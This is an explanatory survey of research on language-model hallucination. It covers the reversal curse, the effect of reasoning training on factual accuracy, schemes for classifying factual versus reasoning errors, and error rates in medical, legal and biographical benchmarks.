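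Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It was right 79 per cent of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 was right at least once in ten attempts for 33 per cent of those pairs. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. GPT-4's training to protect private individuals may have suppressed some answers, but that cannot explain why the first Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

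Models easily reverse a statement such as "A is B" when it is in the prompt, so their failure to reverse one learned in training comes from how training stores the fact, not from an inability to make the inference. Models attach stored information to the tokens of a name, so training on "A is B" may attach B to A without attaching A to B. The model then effectively lacks the fact when a question starts from B, which makes the error closer to a factual hallucination than to a bad inference. A tool can often avoid this error by putting the relevant document in the prompt.

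Different training can help too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained with a different objective. On one reversal task GLM answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time and Llama never did, but a new fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved results on reversal tasks. They argue that training on more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that they may appear in only one order.

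### Reasoning models since 2024

In 2024, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 94.9 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 57.1 per cent for GPT-3.5 the year before, and its score barely fell when the problems were longer. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller reasoning models, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on problems from the AMC and AIME, two American competitions for secondary-school pupils. The GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scores are therefore a poor guide to what a new tool can do. The same caution applies to the results on irrelevant details and reversal, which date from 2023 and 2024.

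Developers usually build a reasoning model in two stages. They fine-tune it on long worked solutions, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes successful attempts more likely. Some developers skip one of the stages. An inexpensive method called *distillation*, for example, skips reinforcement learning and uses only worked solutions written by a stronger model.

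### Does reasoning training cause more factual errors?

Each step of reasoning can derive something new from a mathematics question, but reasoning cannot supply a fact about an obscure singer that the model never stored. It may still help the model recall a fact or compare candidate answers, though it also gives the model more room to introduce false claims.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that the effect of reasoning training on factual accuracy depends on how the developers trained the model. They compared reasoning models with related models that lacked this training, using two sets of factual questions and giving the models no documents to consult. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, which its makers chose because they were hard for GPT-4. The other set was 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, which is easier. The model Qwen3-32B graded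 the answers. The table shows the percentage correct before and after reasoning training for some of the models.

| Reasoning training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Worked solutions only | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
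| Worked solutions only | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

All four models that had both stages improved on both tests, while most models with only one stage got worse on at least one test. The Llama rows are DeepSeek's distilled versions, which developers may choose for their better reasoning. On these figures, replacing Llama 3.1 8B with its distilled version lowers TriviaQA accuracy by 16 points.

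These figures measure accuracy rather than hallucination, so abstentions and unfinished replies lower them too. Yao and colleagues describe a model that repeated the same quotation until it ran out of space and never gave a final answer, which they count as a hallucination. In another case, a model concluded in its reasoning that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, but then answered Fred Hager. Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's. They compared existing models from several developers instead of training their own, so differences in training data could explain part of the pattern.

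Other evidence suggests the opposite. Yao and colleagues note that OpenAI found more hallucination in its o3 model than in the earlier o1. According to a survey by Hu and colleagues, Li and Ng (2025) found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucinations even after training on worked solutions, and another group found that longer reasoning does not reliably make answers more accurate. Hu and colleagues conclude that evidence is growing that reasoning models hallucinate more, but that researchers still disagree about models trained with both worked solutions and reinforcement learning. Two of the survey's authors also worked on the Yao study.

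To avoid comparing different models, Wang and colleagues, in a July 2026 paper, ran each Qwen3 model twice on TriviaQA, once with written reasoning and once without. For the 8B model, reasoning turned 11.7 per cent of all answers from wrong to right and 7.5 per cent from right to wrong. Accuracy rose from 52 to 56 per cent, but the model lost about one in seven of the answers it had got right without reasoning. For example, it correctly answered that Australia administers Christmas Island when it didn't reason, but when it did, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

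Similar reversals appeared at every model size from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the models' reasoning often contained phrases such as "But wait". Some of the changes were probably due to chance, because the researchers sampled answers at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, and at those settings two runs without any reasoning would also have disagreed on some questions. A third run in either mode would have shown how many answers change by chance.

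The proposed remedy is to train the model on answers with and without reasoning together. For each question, the model produces six answers with reasoning and two without, and training favours those that score above the group's average. This makes the model less likely to produce reasoning that turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one. The 8B model's average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 27.6 to 29.6 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent after reinforcement learning on reasoned answers alone. Qwen3-32B graded the answers during both training and testing, so part of this small gain may come from the model learning to produce answers that this grader marks as correct.

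## Telling a factual error from a reasoning error

A false answer does not always show whether the model lacked a fact or reasoned wrongly from the facts it had. Mozart was born in January 1756 and died in December 1791, aged 35. If a model answers that he died at 36, it may have recalled his birth year as 1755 and subtracted correctly, or it may have recalled both years correctly and subtracted wrongly. If the model looked up his dates, it would avoid the first mistake but could still make the second.

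### The two definitions

A factual hallucination occurs when a model lacks knowledge or recalls it wrongly, whereas a reasoning hallucination occurs even though the model had the facts it needed. Because the definitions depend on an error's cause rather than its subject, a wrong number can be either kind.

A model has access to a fact if the prompt contains it or the model can recall it. Anyone can check the prompt, but finding out what a model can recall takes a test. Sometimes the model's written working shows that it had the facts. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Qwen3 model that had to add up the proper divisors of 220, the smaller numbers that divide it exactly. The model listed all eleven correctly but gave their sum as 304 instead of 284. This is a reasoning hallucination because the model had all the facts it needed.

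### Competing classifications

Many researchers instead classify an error by what it conflicts with. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *factuality* from *faithfulness*. A factuality hallucination contradicts real-world facts, such as the claim that Edison invented the telephone, or cannot be verified, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, a supplied text or the model's own earlier statements. For example, a model might answer a question that the user asked it to translate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this division.

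Huang and colleagues treat logical inconsistency as a kind of faithfulness hallucination. In their example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then writes x = 3. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the category to answers that contradict the reasoning before them. Faithfulness hallucination therefore includes both a division error and a failure to translate when asked, although the two have different causes and need different remedies.

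An older distinction is between *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied source, as when an article reports that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and the summary says the regulator rejected it. Huang and colleagues call a statement extrinsic if the available sources neither support nor contradict it, so it may be true. But *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses the word for statements inconsistent with the training data or with reality.

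In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) sort hallucinations by remedy. They match *knowledge-based* hallucinations with retrieval (fetching documents for the model to answer from) and *logic-based* ones with methods that improve reasoning. They call errors with both causes "composite". This scheme comes closest to the division between factual and reasoning hallucinations, but its knowledge-based class also includes failures to use relevant information properly. If a model ignores a fact in its prompt, they would class the error as knowledge-based, while the definition above would class it as a reasoning hallucination. They note that the scheme does not cover every cause.

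"Reasoning hallucination" has conflicting meanings. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI, defines it as a "logically coherent yet factually unsound chain". If a model correctly calculates Mozart's age from the wrong birth year, its answer fits this definition, even though the only mistake is factual. *ReasoningLens* (2026) lists factual hallucinations under "knowledge error", one of five kinds of reasoning error.

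*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three classes: factual, faithfulness and logical. The table shows where a simple arithmetic slip belongs in four of these schemes. Two of the placements come from examples given by Huang and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, and the other two follow from the schemes' definitions.

| Scheme | Main classes | Class of an arithmetic slip |
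|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Factuality, faithfulness | Faithfulness |
| Li, Fu and colleagues | Knowledge-based, logic-based | Logic-based |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Factual, faithfulness, logical | Logical, arguably also factual |
| Hu and colleagues | Context conflict, factual error | Factual error |

Two studies could therefore examine the same answers and report very different shares of "factual" errors.

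### True answers reached by bad reasoning

Li, Wang and colleagues also describe a *procedural* hallucination, in which every statement in the answer is true but the model reached it through flawed reasoning or without evidence in its training data. They count this as a hallucination because the answer is right only by coincidence. For example, cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct value of 1/4, but doing the same in 16/62 gives 1/2 instead of 8/31.

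Their formal definition is broader than this description because it covers any true statement that no single training example supports, which would include sound inferences. For example, if one document states that Ann is older than Bea and another that Bea is older than Cat, neither alone supports the correct conclusion that Ann is older than Cat.

When a model reaches a true conclusion through a false step, only the step is a reasoning hallucination, and a grader who checks only final answers will miss it. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examined outputs in which the chosen option, the reasoning or both were wrong. On one set of true-or-false questions, about 96 per cent of a Gemma model's flawed outputs combined wrong reasoning with a correct guess. On multiple-choice questions, about 11 per cent of GPT-4o's flawed outputs correctly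 chose the option "something else" after wrong steps.

### Asking about the failed step separately

Hu and colleagues developed a procedure for finding out whether a model had the knowledge that a failed step required:

1. The model answers a question and writes out its working.
2. A larger model, acting as judge, compares the final answer with the known solution.
3. If the answer is wrong, the judge finds the first sentence that led the working astray.
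4. The judge decides whether that sentence contradicts the problem or the earlier working (a context conflict) or is wrong in itself (a factual error).
5. For a factual error, the judge rewrites the sentence as a separate question, and the researchers put it to the original model without the earlier working.

If the model gets the separate question wrong, Hu and colleagues attribute the error to a knowledge gap. If it answers correctly, they conclude that the context caused the error. For example, suppose the model's working contains "If a + b = 5 and ab = 6, then a² + b² = 11". The separate question gives the same two equations and asks for a² + b². A model that gives the right answer, 13, can evidently do that step.

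Researchers tested two 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, one of them a reasoning model, on 2,500 problems from a mathematics dataset. In July 2026 they reported that nearly 70 per cent of the hallucinated cases were errors caused by context. The table gives the results for the version without reasoning training, as percentages of all 2,500 answers. The second judge assessed the same working.

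| Outcome | Judged by Qwen3-235B | Judged by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 66.32 | 64.40 |
| Context conflict | 7.12 | 10.20 |
| Knowledge gap | 3.80 | 4.40 |
| Error caused by context | 22.76 | 21.00 |

Errors caused by context made up about 68 per cent of the failures according to the first judge and 59 per cent according to the second. The judges mostly differed over which errors to call context conflicts. A model that misstates something in the problem also had the fact it needed, so context conflicts count as reasoning hallucinations too. Together, the two categories account for 89 per cent of failures according to one judge and 88 per cent according to the other, and knowledge gaps make up the remaining 11 or 12 per cent.

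These shares probably do not apply to questions about history or medicine. In this dataset, a "factual error" is usually a wrong calculation or a misused rule, and the judge's instructions include 7 × 8 = 54 as an example. The multiplication table appears many times in even a small model's training data, but the model may never have stored an obscure singer's birthday. Hu and colleagues did not run the procedure on GPT-3.5 or Llama.

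The separate question also changes more than the context, because it gathers all the necessary information in one place and asks for a single result, which may make the step easier. The procedure never has the model repeat the step after the same earlier working, so some errors blamed on context may have been random slips that a second attempt would have fixed. A wrong answer to the separate question is also ambiguous, because the model may recall the rule correctly but be unable to do the calculation. The judge examines the working only when the final answer is wrong, so the procedure misses bad steps that lead to a right answer.

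Hu and colleagues offer some further evidence that context affects accuracy. When they added irrelevant information to GSM8K problems without changing the answers, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 75.1 per cent for the model without reasoning training and from 94.8 to 81.5 per cent for the reasoning version.

### Misstating a fact the model knows

In a similar test of general knowledge, reported in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3.1 8B and two other models each trivia question six times. They treated an answer as known if the model gave it all six times and as unknown if it never did, and excluded the cases in between. They then asked the known questions again with different prompts. One asked for factual and precise answers, one imitated a particular kind of person, one described a mediocre student taking a hard test,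 and one began with three false answers to other questions.

Llama gave wrong answers to between 5 and 16 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly all six times, depending on the prompt and the set of questions. The false examples caused the most errors, but Llama also made errors when the prompt asked for factual answers. With that prompt, it named the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal, although it had earlier correctly named the polar bear. The prompts contained fewer worked examples than the original test, so their wording may not explain all of the errors.

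The Greenland answer contains no inference, so it is a factual hallucination caused by wrong recall. If the same slip occurs in the middle of a longer argument, both definitions apply, because it is also a false step that the model took despite having the fact. Someone classifying such an error can ask the model for the fact separately and count the false step as a reasoning hallucination if the model answers correctly.

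### Med-HALT, a medical test of both kinds

Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2023), in *Med-HALT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, several Llama 2 models and others on reasoning and memory separately. Most of the reasoning questions came from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States. The researchers adapted them in three ways:

- In the *false confidence* test, the model reviews a randomly suggested answer to an exam question and judges whether it is right.
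- In the *none of the above* test, that phrase replaces the correct option, so the model has to reject all the others.
- In the *fake questions* test, the model faces nonsensical questions and should recognise them as such.

The first two tests had 18,866 questions each and the third had 1,858. The memory tests used 4,916 articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. In one of these tests, a model had to give an article's title from its PubMed number. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

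| Model | False confidence | None of the above | Fake questions | Title from number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.15 | 27.64 | 71.64 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.45 | 69.49 | 58.72 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 42.21 | 77.53 | 97.26 | 0.12 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.34 | 14.96 | 5.49 | 0.81 |

GPT-3.5 gave the right title for about 14 of the 4,916 articles, and Llama 2 70B for about 6. This test isolates recall, because nobody can work out a title from an arbitrary number. But it reveals little about more common medical knowledge, since even a well-informed doctor would fail it.

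Some of the other memory scores look unreliable. Four models scored exactly 40.46 per cent on at least one of the two tests in which they had to find an article's web link. They are unlikely to have remembered the same number of links, so the grading may have marked one fixed response, such as "Unknown", as correct for that share of the articles. GPT-3.5's scores on the two tests, 39.10 and 40.45 per cent, are close to the same figure and may not measure recall either.

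The reasoning tests also measure factual knowledge. One exam question asks for the main cause of mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. The answer is rheumatic disease. If "none of the above" replaces that option, a model that doesn't know the cause may choose congenital disease. The test would record this factual hallucination as a reasoning failure.

"None of the above" is the right answer to every question in the test of that name, so a model that always chose it would score 100 per cent. Llama 2 7B scored 69 per cent on this test and less than 1 per cent on the false confidence test, which suggests a preference for that option more than an ability to eliminate wrong answers. GPT-3.5 scored 27.64 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options. Llama 2 70B's 50-point lead over GPT-3.5 on this test is therefore weak evidence that it reasoned better.

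The required format affected the scores too. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read, and Pal and colleagues counted malformed output as failure. Llama 2 70B Chat's responses were malformed 41.1 per cent of the time on the false confidence test and 24.92 per cent of the time on the "none of the above" test. Leaving those responses out raises its score from 13 to about 23 per cent on the first test and from 15 to about 20 per cent on the second. On the fake questions, none of its output was malformed, but it still scored only 5.49 per cent. The base model scored 97.26 per cent on the same questions, so chat training may have made Llama 2 more likely to answer nonsense.

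### Hard cases

**A correct calculation can give a wrong answer if it starts from a wrong date.** If a model writes that Mozart was born in 1755, died in 1791 and was therefore 36, the birth year and the age are both false, but the subtraction is right. Classification should start with the birth year, because it is the first false statement. If the model also gives 1755 when asked for the year separately, the error is factual. If it gives 1756, or if the user had supplied 1756 in the prompt, the model had the fact and the error is in reasoning. The wrong age follows from the wrong birth year and isn't a separate reasoning error, although a grader who checks each claim separately will mark both as false.

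**A user's question may contain a false premise.** For example, someone might ask why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, when he won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect. A model that accepts the premise makes a reasoning error if it can give the right reason for the prize when asked directly, and a factual error if it can't. A test that checks only whether the answer is consistent with the prompt might miss both kinds of error.

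Pal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and the older text-davinci-003 which biopsy finding would show that a mermaid had Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that changes the lining of the gullet. GPT-3.5 chose the finding that doctors look for in people and explained how it would apply to mermaids. Text-davinci-003 answered "I do not know" and pointed out that mermaids are fictional. GPT-3.5 almost certainly had that fact too, so its answer seems to fit the definition of a reasoning hallucination. But the question is so openly absurd that a person might also treat the mermaid as hypothetical, and an answer given on those terms need not be false.

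**A true claim may have an invented source.** Suppose a model correctly writes that smoking causes lung cancer but cites a paper that does not exist. The citation is a fabricated answer, a kind of factual hallucination. Graders should treat the medical claim and the citation as two claims, because someone who checks only the first will miss the fabrication.

**One response can contain several kinds of error.** In an example from Li, Wang and colleagues, a user asks about Joe Biden's achievements as president. The response says his presidency began in 2020 instead of January 2021, credits him with a tariff policy from Donald Trump's term, and never describes his achievements. The researchers find a factual, a logical and a faithfulness hallucination in it. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025), a study of mistakes in an earth science exam, counts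 each error as half a case when an answer contains two. This keeps the total equal to the number of wrong answers, but the counts don't show which error came first or whether it caused the other.

### How the distinction helps in practice

Looking up a reliable source can repair a factual hallucination, but rewording the prompt usually can't if the model lacks the knowledge. When Simhi and colleagues prompted Llama to give entirely factual answers regardless of any problems in the text, it corrected 17 to 27 per cent of its errors on known facts but only 1 to 2 per cent on unknown ones. A tool that only prompts its model to be accurate will therefore correct almost no errors about facts the model never learned.

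Providing a source helps less when the model already has the facts and misuses them. MedCity News (2024) reported on a study of medical summaries, 50 from Llama 3 and 50 from GPT-4o. Researchers found 53 instances of incorrect reasoning and 271 inconsistencies about medical events in Llama's summaries. They found 114 and 327, respectively, in GPT-4o's, which were longer. The models already had the source text, so adding another copy would not have fixed these errors. Someone had to compare each summary with the record and check that every conclusion followed from it.

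A calculation can be checked by redoing each step with a calculator, but a verbal argument is harder to check. *AnesSuite* (2025), a set of tests for anaesthesiology, has a larger model judge the logic of each sentence without verifying isolated facts. The most common errors it found were conclusions that don't follow and claims that go beyond the evidence. The larger model also checks for confusion of cause and effect and for treatments that would be unsafe for the patient. Recognising an unsafe treatment takes medical knowledge, so even this check is not purely logical.

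Models cannot reliably check their own steps. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Tyen and colleagues (2024) identifying models' limited ability to detect errors as a main weakness in their reasoning. The 2026 paper proposes a prompt with five questions about common mistakes, such as misreading the problem.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer can also fail. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that a model's wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on than off in all ten comparisons. Matching answers may therefore all contain the same mistake.

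Agreement between attempts was still useful in training. Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model to favour steps that agreed with its other attempts at the same problem, giving more weight to attempts that reached the right answer. Errors caused by context fell from 22.8 to 16.9 per cent of all answers, while knowledge gaps fell only from 3.8 to 3.2 per cent. This training relied on known correct answers, which a tool usually lacks when a user asks a new question, so the tool has to check the steps themselves.

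## How often the models gave false answers, and how the rates are calculated

In one study of American case law, GPT-3.5's error rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the question. Much of that variation comes from the difficulty of the questions and the wording of the prompts. Published rates also differ because researchers divide the number of false answers by different totals.

### Four rates from the same answers

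Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains from 10. Suppose also that each of the 90 answers contains ten claims, and that each wrong answer contains two false ones.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per question | 30 wrong answers / 100 questions | 30% |
| Per attempt | 30 wrong answers / 90 attempted answers | 33.3% |
| Per failure | 30 wrong answers / 40 questions not answered correctly | 75% |
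| Per claim | 60 false claims / 900 claims | 6.7% |

The rate per question can be used to estimate how many false answers a tool will produce from a given number of questions. Someone who already has an answer needs the rate per attempt, which excludes questions the model declined to answer.

The rate per failure is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, including those it abstains from. It can change differently from the other rates. If the model abstained from 20 of the questions it now gets wrong, it would give only ten wrong answers, and its rate per failure would fall from 75 to 25 per cent. If it learned the answers to those 20 questions instead, it would still give only ten wrong answers, but the rate per failure would fall only to 50 per cent.

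Even if few claims are false, a large share of responses can contain at least one false claim. If a response makes 35 claims and each has a 2 per cent chance of being false, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one false claim is 51 per cent. The rate also depends on how it is averaged. If one response has one false claim out of ten and another has one out of two, 2 of the 12 claims are false, or 17 per cent, but the average of the two responses' rates (10 and 50 per cent) is 30 per cent.

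All these rates require an answer key. Without one, researchers can calculate a minimum error rate by asking each question twice and counting contradictions, because two contradictory answers cannot both be true. If a model contradicts itself on 40 of 100 questions, at least 40 of its 200 answers are false, so its error rate is at least 20 per cent. The true rate may be much higher, because a model can give the same false answer twice or give two different false answers.

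### Questions about American court cases

Public records contain the correct answers to many questions about court cases. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) put more than 800,000 queries to four models, over 200,000 to each. The models were GPT-3.5 (the gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 snapshot), Llama 2 (the 13-billion-parameter chat version), GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

The researchers drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin. They spread the sample across years and, for the lower courts, across regions. They wrote 14 tasks, ranging from confirming that a case exists to stating its central holding, the legal rule that later courts take from it.

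For nine tasks, the researchers checked the models' answers against case-law databases. They set the temperature to 0 and counted abstentions as correct behaviour, so the error rates are percentages of all questions asked, including those the model declined to answer. The pooled error rates were 58 per cent for GPT-4, 69 per cent for GPT-3.5, 72 per cent for PaLM 2 and 88 per cent for Llama 2. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 when the prompt included three worked examples.

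| Question | GPT-3.5: Supreme Court | GPT-3.5: appeals | GPT-3.5: district | Llama 2: Supreme Court | Llama 2: appeals | Llama 2: district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real case? | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Which court decided it? | 0.0 | 64.1 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 67.9 | 87.0 |
| What is its citation? | 64.1 | 92.0 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 83.0 | 96.7 | 94.1 | 88.1 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
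| Did it affirm or reverse? | 49.6 | 48.9 | – | 50.2 | 50.1 | – |
| Give a quotation from it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Name a case it cites | 91.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| When did the court overrule it? | 97.6 | – | – | 98.4 | – | – |
| Does it agree with this other case? | 45.8 | – | – | 50.0 | – | – |

Some of these rates should be compared with random guessing. A court either affirmed or reversed the decision below, so guessing would be wrong half the time, and both models did about that badly. Naming the court was trivial for Supreme Court cases, because the prompt included the citation and only Supreme Court cases appear in *U.S. Reports*. By contrast, the appeals court series covers 13 courts, and the district court series covers 94. GPT-3.5's pooled rate of 69 per cent therefore averages very easy questions with very hard ones.

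GPT-3.5's error rate on the quotation task depended heavily on the prompt. With three worked examples, it gave a false quotation every time. Without them, its error rate was 22.9 per cent for the Supreme Court and zero for the other courts, largely because it abstained. The examples apparently led it to supply a quotation whether or not it could recall one. Dahl and colleagues preferred prompts with examples partly to get past the caution that companies train into their models. The pooled rates for all four models were also lower without examples, so the published rates of 69 and 88 per cent partly reflect prompts that encouraged the models to answer.

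### Contradictions about what a case decided

Databases rarely record the facts, the central question or the holding of a case in a form that software can check. For five tasks that asked for this kind of information, Dahl and colleagues instead asked each model the same question twice at a temperature of 1 and counted contradictions between the answers. They used only 100 cases from each level of court. They used GPT-4 to identify the contradictions, and in a check of 100 queries it agreed with two researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

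When asked for a case's central holding, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself in 73 per cent of Supreme Court cases, 87 per cent of appeals court cases and 73 per cent of district court cases. Llama 2 did so in 92, 95 and 84 per cent respectively. Mündler and colleagues (2023), whom the legal researchers cite, ran a similar test on general questions and found a rate of about 14 per cent for GPT-3.5.

These percentages are lower bounds on the share of cases in which at least one of two answers was false. The study presents them as lower bounds on the hallucination rate, but the minimum share of individual answers that were false is half as large, because each contradiction proves only one false answer per pair. For GPT-3.5 on Supreme Court holdings, that minimum is 36.5 per cent.

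The true rate could still be far above that minimum, since the method cannot detect a false answer that the model gives twice. For example, GPT-4 contradicted itself about what happened after a Supreme Court decision in only 8 per cent of cases, because it tended to answer that the litigation had ended there, although many cases go back to a lower court.

### Obscure cases and invented ones

Models make more mistakes about rare facts, and the legal results mostly follow that pattern. Error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts. Dahl and colleagues measured the prominence of Supreme Court cases by their position in the network of citations between cases. Error rates for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence, but Llama 2's did not. All four models did worst on the oldest and newest decisions and best on those from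 about 1953 to 1969.

The models' wrong answers also tended to be well-known names. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Joseph Story, a famous nineteenth-century justice, far more often than was correct.

Geography fits the pattern less well. The models did relatively well on the appeals courts that cover New York and California, but worst on the one in Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally regard as the most influential. The differences were small, with average rates of false answers between about 68 and 76 per cent.

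GPT-3.5's near-perfect score on whether a case exists is very weak evidence that it could tell real cases from invented ones, because it also answered "yes" for most invented cases. When the researchers asked about invented cases such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong", GPT-3.5 said that 66 per cent of the Supreme Court cases, 80 per cent of the appeals cases and 97 per cent of the district cases were real.

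Llama 2 made the opposite error, denying that real cases existed. With worked examples in the prompt, it denied all of them. Without examples, it denied between 16 and 30 per cent of the real cases and accepted none of the invented ones. Dahl and colleagues conclude that it just tends to deny a case's existence, but the results without examples suggest that it could partly tell real cases from invented ones. Invented names such as SolarFlare may have made this easy.

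The researchers also asked questions with false premises. Some asked about a dissent by a judge who had not dissented, and others asked for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a decision it never overruled. An answer counted as correct if the model rejected the premise or declined to supply the information. The failure rate was 2 per cent for Llama 2, 52 per cent for GPT-3.5, 69 per cent for GPT-4 and 99 per cent for PaLM 2. GPT-3.5 failed less often on the invented dissents (34 and 41 per cent) than on the invented overrulings (82 per cent).

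Llama 2's 2 per cent is misleading because the model often rejected the false premise by replying that the case or judge did not exist, although all the cases and judges were real. Dahl and colleagues counted these replies as successes, even though they would misinform a user, because their other tasks already penalise the same mistake. In *Hallucinating Law* (2024), a summary for Stanford HAI, the researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 accepted false premises because it was trained to follow instructions.

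These figures don't measure how often an ordinary user would get a false legal answer. The sample gives an obscure case from 1850 the same weight as a landmark from 1965, and users may ask about the landmark more often. But someone without a lawyer is likely to need the law of a local district court, where the models did worst.

### Biographies, counted fact by fact

GPT-3.5 did better when it could choose what to write. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and a second group checked every fact against Wikipedia. A model's score is the average share of supported facts per biography, excluding people it declined to write about.

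ChatGPT, then running a GPT-3.5 model, scored 58.3 per cent, and the older text-davinci-003 scored 42.5 per cent. The remaining 41.7 per cent of ChatGPT's facts include some that annotators marked as irrelevant rather than false, often because they depended on an earlier false statement. The table shows the breakdown of facts, excluding abstentions.

| Model | Abstained | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant |
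|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.5% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% |
| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 9.3% | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% |

About a third of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies lacked support, while 69 per cent of its answers about court cases were false. A model writing a biography can mention a person's nationality and profession and leave out whatever it cannot recall, but a question about a citation has one right answer. The rates are also calculated differently, since the biography rate is a share of facts and the court-case rate is a share of answers.

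ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts on average, so very few can have been fully supported. Forty per cent of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Its score fell from about 80 per cent for the people mentioned most often in a large body of training text to 16 per cent for those mentioned least. Facts near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies tend to open with widely repeated information and because early errors lead to later ones.

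The share of statements that are false is probably somewhat lower than the share without support in Wikipedia. When the researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, they found that 3 were annotators' mistakes, 5 were opinions copied from Wikipedia and 1 came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia. Others, such as an actor's donations to charity, counted as errors only because Wikipedia did not mention them.

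Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues automated the check and used it to grade biographies that 12 models wrote of 500 other people. Two of the models, Alpaca and Vicuna, were chat models that people outside Meta had made from its first Llama. In their 7-billion-parameter versions, about 40 per cent of each model's facts were supported. But Alpaca wrote 17 facts per biography and Vicuna 46, so each Alpaca biography contained about 10 unsupported facts and each Vicuna biography about 27. GPT-4 and ChatGPT also had similar shares of supported facts, though GPT-4 wrote 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT 37.

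### Invented references and other uses

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) extended the method of counting small units to nine uses of language models. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

| Use | Prompts | Unit counted | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 1,085 | Each package the code imports | The public index of Python packages |
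| Finding scientific references | 1,780 | Each title | Semantic Scholar, an index of papers |
| Summarising a news article | 1,278 | Each fact | The article, with GPT-3.5 as grader |
| Simplifying a text | 1,000 | Each fact | The original text, with GPT-3.5 as grader |
| Writing a biography | 682 | Each fact | Wikipedia, by Min and colleagues' method |
| Answering yes or no with a justification | 1,500 | The answer | Known answers |
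| Counting and listing items | 1,014 | Each listed item | Fixed lists |
| Describing a meeting between people who never overlapped | 1,500 | The whole response | A refusal check, with Llama 2 70B as grader |
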